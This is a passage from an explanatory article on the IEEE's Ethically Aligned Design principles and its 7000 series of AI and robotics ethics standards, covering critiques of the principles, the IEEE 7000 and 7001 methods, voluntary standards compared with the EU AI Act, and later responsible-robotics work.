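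A second objection is that the principles are too broad to guide anyone. Some are impossible to satisfy if taken literally. No company can guard against "all potential misuses" of a product, and the recommendation under that principle is only that creators should know the methods of misuse and minimise the opportunities for them. The transparency principle requires that the basis of a decision "always" be discoverable, but the same committee wrote in its discussion of competence that machine learning might leave no clear record of how a system reached its current state.

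The Initiative answered that the principles are only the top layer. Readers of the First Edition are meant to find the issues and recommendations relevant to their product and use them as a simple impact assessment. A table helps them choose among the nine chapters on specific subjects, but it links human rights and well-being to all nine, so it narrows the search very little for those two principles. An engineer would get more help from a specific proposal, such as the recorder for accident investigators, than from the principles.

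The principles can also conflict. In 2016 the committee on embedding values used the term "moral overload" for this problem. A system is usually subject to many norms at once, and some of them may clash. The law committee dealt with one such conflict, where a court needs to understand a program but its maker wants to protect a trade secret. It suggested that good evidence of effectiveness could justify trust without revealing the secret. That is a sensible way to decide whether a tool works in general, but it would be less useful to a defendant who wanted to know why the tool had produced a particular result in their own case. The First Edition has no general rule for ranking the principles.

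Finally, EAD is not binding. Seven of the eight principles use the word "shall", which marks a requirement in an IEEE standard but has no such force here. Organisations may adopt whichever parts they like, and a company could endorse all eight principles without changing anything it does. The Initiative itself called Version 2 a "working reference tool" and left enforcement to other instruments. The First Edition recommends regulation and calls for certification involving public authorities. By 2019 the Initiative had also inspired fourteen standards projects and a certification programme. The objection describes EAD accurately, but whether it matters depends on what became of those projects.

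### Claims of influence on policy

In the First Edition, the Initiative offered uneven evidence for its claim of "tangible and visible results" from its work with the United Nations, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

In its most specific claim, about the European Union, the Initiative wrote that a group of experts advising the European Commission had named EAD as a major source of inspiration in its draft ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Even if the Initiative's description is accurate, an advisory group's draft is not EU law, and an acknowledgement does not show which passages came from EAD.

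The Initiative stated that EAD had been "guiding policy creation" at the OECD and the United Nations, but it named no document that either body had produced as a result. EAD could have influenced the OECD through Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, who belonged to both the principles committee and the OECD's expert group on AI. Their membership shows that people in the expert group knew EAD well, but not that they changed the OECD's text.

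Similar wording would not settle the question of influence either, because the Initiative also borrowed ideas from other organisations. It based its principle of well-being on OECD guidelines for measuring quality of life, and its principle of human rights on United Nations treaties. It also cited the European draft guidelines in its discussion of trust. A later OECD or UN document calling for AI that respects human rights and improves well-being could have taken both ideas from that organisation's own earlier work.

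## The 7000 series standards and later IEEE work, 2016 to 2026

The principles in EAD named values but gave engineers no procedure for building them into a product. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) counts more than 80 institutions that had published similar lists, and argues that companies still lacked a repeatable method for acting on them. A standard could supply both a method and tests. For example, an IEEE announcement that Intellectual Property Watch reprinted in 2017 said the project on fail-safe design would measure how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong.

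### How a proposal becomes a standard

A committee in one of the IEEE's societies requests authorisation for a project. The New Standards Committee of IEEE SA then reviews the request and advises the Standards Board. Each authorisation has an end date. For example, the committee recommended approving several new projects from June 2024 until December 2028 (IEEE Standards Association, 2024). It can also recommend changing or withdrawing a project, as it did in *22 Oct 2025 NesCom recommendations* (IEEE Standards Association, 2025).

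A working group of volunteers, who need not belong to the IEEE, then writes the text. A balloting group votes on it, and the Standards Board decides whether to approve it. Work on IEEE 7000, the standard on ethics in system design, began in 2016. The board approved the text on 16 June 2021, and the IEEE published it that September. According to the front matter of the standard's international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the IEEE sets rules to keep the process fair but does not test the accuracy of what the volunteers write.

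### The first eleven projects

IEEE SA had published eight of the first eleven projects by January 2026, according to its *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects*. Records from later in 2026 show no publication of the other three.

| Number | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Published, 2021 |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published, 2021 |
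| 7002 | Data privacy process | Published, 2022 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published, 2024 |
| P7004 | Data about children and students | Active project, March 2026 |
| 7005 | Employers' use of employee data | Published, 2021 |
| P7006 | Personal data AI agent | Probably lapsed; authorisation expired in 2021 |
| 7007 | Ontology for ethically driven robots | Published, 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and other systems | Active project, August 2026 |
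| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published, 2024 |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published as a recommended practice, 2020 |

P7006 concerned a software agent that looks after one person's data, an idea that also appears in EAD. DataEthics.eu's *IEEE New Standards Project* describes an agent that would represent its owner when machines make decisions with one another. The project's authorisation, IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), ran until 31 December 2021. IEEE Standards Association's *09-Dec-2025 NesCom Agenda* (2025) lists a batch of projects for administrative withdrawal, but there is no known withdrawal notice for P7006. A related standard, IEEE 7012-2025, was published and covers privacy terms that a person can offer and a machine can read and accept.

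Both unfinished projects have changed since 2017. IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* dates the authorisation of P7004 to June 2020, although the project was already under way in 2017, so IEEE SA appears to have restarted it. P7008, which RAS sponsors, deals with open or hidden suggestions that influence what people do or feel, such as a companion robot's sigh when its owner reaches for a cigarette. The 2017 announcement described a standard that would set out concepts and methods. The current text, IEEE Standards Association's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, would also require organisations to produce evidence that they had tried to prevent harm.

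### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 contains five processes. An organisation explores the context in which people will use a system, elicits and ranks ethical values, turns them into requirements, designs against threats to those requirements, and keeps stakeholders informed.

Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group, and Winkler illustrate the method with a fashion shop that wants to track the location of its older customers indoors. The team first describes how the system would work and whom it would affect. It then discusses three questions with a broad group of stakeholders:

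- **Utilitarianism:** which values would the system help or harm if many people used it?
- **Virtue ethics:** how would it affect people's character in the long run?
- **Duty ethics:** which principles does the team consider so important that society should keep them?

If the local culture has a different ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. In three case studies, stakeholders answering these questions identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna listed 54 ways it might violate values and 63 values it might promote.

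A specialist called the Value Lead helps the team group the answers into core values, such as privacy, and more specific qualities that support them, such as informed consent. The team consults the law and the philosophical literature to add any qualities the stakeholders missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They have to consider, among other things, existing ethical guidelines, whether the system is good for society, and whether it uses people merely as a means.

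Students who had read a standard list of values named privacy as the shop's main ethical challenge. Others, who had visited the shop and talked to customers, found that helpfulness mattered most and that older people would share their location in return for quick service. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that teams should not start from ready-made lists. But this was only a classroom exercise, and their method brings the lists back when teams rank the values, and the law may well put privacy above helpfulness again at that stage.

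The team then writes an "ethical value requirement" for each quality. For informed consent, the requirement could be that customers can easily agree to tracking after reading information a layperson understands. Some requirements concern the organisation instead of the software. For example, a help button on the customer's phone is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to respond.

For each technical requirement, the team identifies what might prevent the system from meeting it and designs a control against each threat. For example, a word limit could keep the consent notice from growing too long to read. When the stakes are high, as in health care, the team also estimates the likelihood and possible damage of each threat and records the risk that remains. A Value Register links every control to the requirement and the value behind it, so an auditor can trace why the team made each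 choice.

The method is hard to adopt late. At one telemedicine company the business purpose was already fixed, and managers were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a platform of the UN children's agency UNICEF, estimated that the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, but said he would use it again. Most of this evidence comes from Spiekermann's own group. It suggests that organisations can carry out the process and that the process uncovers many possible harms, but it does not show that the finished products are better.

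IEEE 7000 does not prescribe what is ethical. According to its text, the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use it. The standard suits systems with a known use, such as a care robot for a nursing home or a chatbot for medical advice, and is less suitable for generic products. This limitation is more serious now that many chatbots run on general-purpose models. A company could apply the standard to a medical chatbot much more easily than to the language model it runs on.

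In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 through a fast-track procedure. This gave the standard recognition outside the IEEE, but its use remained voluntary.

### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 provides the testable levels of transparency that EAD had called for. RAS co-sponsored it with two other IEEE societies that cover vehicles and transport, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

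*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of the working group, explains a late draft of the standard. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. It applies to robots and to software such as loan recommendation systems. It sets a separate scale for each of five stakeholder groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

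For users, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive guide or simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?" The group left level 5 undefined for users. For accident investigators, the scale starts with a simple recording device. Higher levels add a log of sensor data and commands, then the robot's main decisions, then the reasons for them, and finally tools for visualising the log.

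The paper scores a fictional teddy bear, RoboTED, which has cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet-connected chatbot. An earlier risk assessment had found that the bear kept no log of events, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The paper scores the bear as if its makers had since added one.

| Stakeholders | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and deception; an interactive online guide |
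| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate; descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A log of sensor data, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

RoboTED has good documentation but cannot explain its actions. If it crawled towards the stairs and a child asked why, it could not answer, because answering requires level 3 for users. An investigator could reconstruct the movement but not the reason for it, because establishing the reason requires level 4.

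Designers can also use the scales to decide in advance how much transparency a product needs. In a second example, a company planning a vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It decides against levels 4 and 5 because the machine has only a few behaviours and does not learn.

The minimum for compliance is level 1 for one group, which a robot could meet with a suitable manual alone. Winfield and colleagues recognise how low this is, and say that a claim of compliance would be misleading without the scores for each group. They also acknowledge that explanations can make users overconfident, and that RoboTED's explanations might reveal private information about the child. In 2021 they considered levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to generate, but under the draft's definition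 an answer counts only if it is honest and relevant to the causes of what the robot did.

### The robot ontology and evidence of use

IEEE 7007-2021, which RAS sponsored, is a set of ontologies, or formal vocabularies that define concepts and the relations between them. Readers need some knowledge of formal logic to follow its axioms (IEEE Standards Association, 2021). Two teams building care robots could use such a vocabulary to make sure they mean the same thing by "privacy", but it would not specify how much privacy a resident should have. Prestes and Houghtaling (2025) report in *Beyond Industry* that people have cited the standard well outside the usual settings for technical standards. These citations show interest in the standard, but they don't show that manufacturers have adopted it.

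Since January 2023 the IEEE has offered selected AI ethics standards free of charge. In the announcement, *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance* (IEEE Standards Association, 2023), an executive of the German testing company TÜV SÜD said the standards would help companies prepare for the European Union's AI Act, and a partner at the consultancy Ernst and Young said they would support the firm's clients. Neither firm was a neutral observer, since Ernst and Young had helped to develop the standards and TÜV SÜD called the IEEE its "natural collaborator".

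IEEE SA also runs a certification programme for organisations and professionals. *IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists the programme's four subjects as transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A certificate gives a company a commercial reason to take these subjects seriously. But free downloads, endorsements and the programme's existence do not show how many companies have changed a product as a result.

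### Voluntary standards and the EU AI Act

The main objection to the series is that companies can ignore it, and those that follow it mostly commit to a procedure. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that the 7000 series, the AI Act and a US government risk framework all give high-level guidance but often lack enforceable controls. Catapang proposes "gates" at each stage of development that would block a system if it missed set thresholds for performance, legal compliance or environmental cost.

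A defender of the series could answer that a procedure can produce testable results. Teams that use IEEE 7000 can put measurable thresholds in their requirements, and compliance with IEEE 7001 depends on whether a particular feature is present. A general procedure also suits a wider range of products than any fixed threshold. This answer is good for IEEE 7001 but weaker for IEEE 7000, because the company that sets the thresholds may benefit from setting them low. Catapang's alternative is also unproven, since the paper leaves empirical tests to future work.

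The AI Act, by contrast, is binding. It bans some uses of AI and requires conformity assessments, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. Work done under IEEE 7000 could help a company prepare that documentation, but according to the standard itself, following it does not amount to legal compliance. Under the Act, systems that meet harmonised European standards are presumed to conform. Recognised European bodies, which do not include the IEEE, write those standards at the European Commission's request. The TÜV SÜD executive said in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, that it "references many of the components" in the IEEE's package, but an overlap in subject matter would not give the IEEE standards any legal status.

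### Global Initiative 2.0 and newer projects

The IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* describes a new phase of the Initiative, which its executive committee agreed on in 2023. Under the phase's central idea, the "Safety First Principle", developers should build safety into AI systems, including generative models, from the outset instead of concentrating on reducing risks. The group planned to make the case for this in a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". It also planned toolkits for industry and government, a community of "AI Safety Champions", a campaign to publicise the 7000 series, and work towards a family of standards for generative AI.

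In October 2026 the IEEE Standards Association still described the report as future work, and the group's page listed no publications. On that page, the association writes that engineers and policymakers often misunderstand "safety" when they apply it to systems that involve people as well as machines. This concern is reasonable, but without the report it is hard to say what the new principle would change. IEEE 7000 already starts before design begins, and it treats ethical problems as risks.

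The standards groups have also completed two texts on emulated empathy, meaning AI that imitates an understanding of people's feelings. IEEE 7014-2024 covers such systems in general, and IEEE 7014.1-2026 covers general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner. Both are listed in the IEEE Standards Association's *PARs Under Development*, a list of projects and publications. The Initiative's affective computing committee had worked on the same subject earlier.

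The P7018 project concerns the security and trustworthiness of generative models. P7022, a project that IEEE SA authorised in March 2026, sets requirements for business use of generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. According to IEEE SA, these requirements cover continuous monitoring and records such as trace logs. But the scope excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning, an important part of what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot.

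The series still covers robots. P7017 is about designing robots that give social assistance so that compliance with the rules is built into them. P7027, listed among the approvals of the IEEE Standards Association (2026), covers safety and trust between people and robots in homes, families and schools, and around children. The EURON Roadmap had raised children's confusion about robot toys twenty years earlier. However, the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology sponsors P7027, not RAS.

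### Ethics in RAS after 2015

RAS continued its own work on ethics, and by 2021 it had a Research and Practice Ethics Committee. In *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021), of the University of Pennsylvania, urged the committee to take up autonomous weapons. They wanted RAS as a whole to debate and adopt a position, which they argued would carry more weight than open letters from groups of prominent roboticists. They proposed starting with a symposium at ICRA in May 2022.

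The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society now has a committee on responsible research and innovation, chaired by Ludovic Righetti. According to the society's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee*, its task is to propose to the society's administrative committee concrete actions on ethical practice, equitable access, human rights and peaceful uses of robots. It also monitors possible misuse of robotics, including the military use of civilian technology. The Technical Committee of 2004 shared that concern but mainly organised workshops and talks.

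In December 2025, the RAS magazine published a broader agenda, *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and its 31 authors include Raja Chatila and AJung Moon, who had both helped to lead the Global Initiative. The paper cites the EURON Roadmap, EAD and discussions at ICRA as earlier steps in the same field. It places moral responsibility on people and not on machines, as the roboethicists of 2011 did.

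They argue mainly that robots are more than AI with a body. Many robots use no AI, and those that use it raise further problems. A delivery robot can hit a pedestrian or film someone who never agreed to use it. People tend to treat moving machines as social beings, and they can't end an encounter with a robot by uninstalling an app. The authors therefore exclude software-only systems from their definition of a robot, which reverses the direction the Global Initiative took in 2016.

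Araiza-Illan and colleagues give the example of two systems for locating a driverless car. The first is right 99% of the time but never detects its errors, so the car relies on a wrong position 1% of the time. The second is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so the car relies on a wrong position only about 0.1% of the time. They argue that the second system is safer, but that researchers would find the first much easier to publish in a leading venue.

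The roadmap acknowledges that most of its authors work in rich Western countries and that it does not cover the law. It lists gaps to fill and suggests who should fill them. In the short term, it calls for better teaching, methods for writing requirements, and practical definitions of explainability and predictability. Reporting systems for irresponsible practices would come later, and work on conflicts between values is expected to take longest. The roadmap also calls for indicators of whether robotics is becoming more responsible, which social scientists and standards committees would develop with input from industry.
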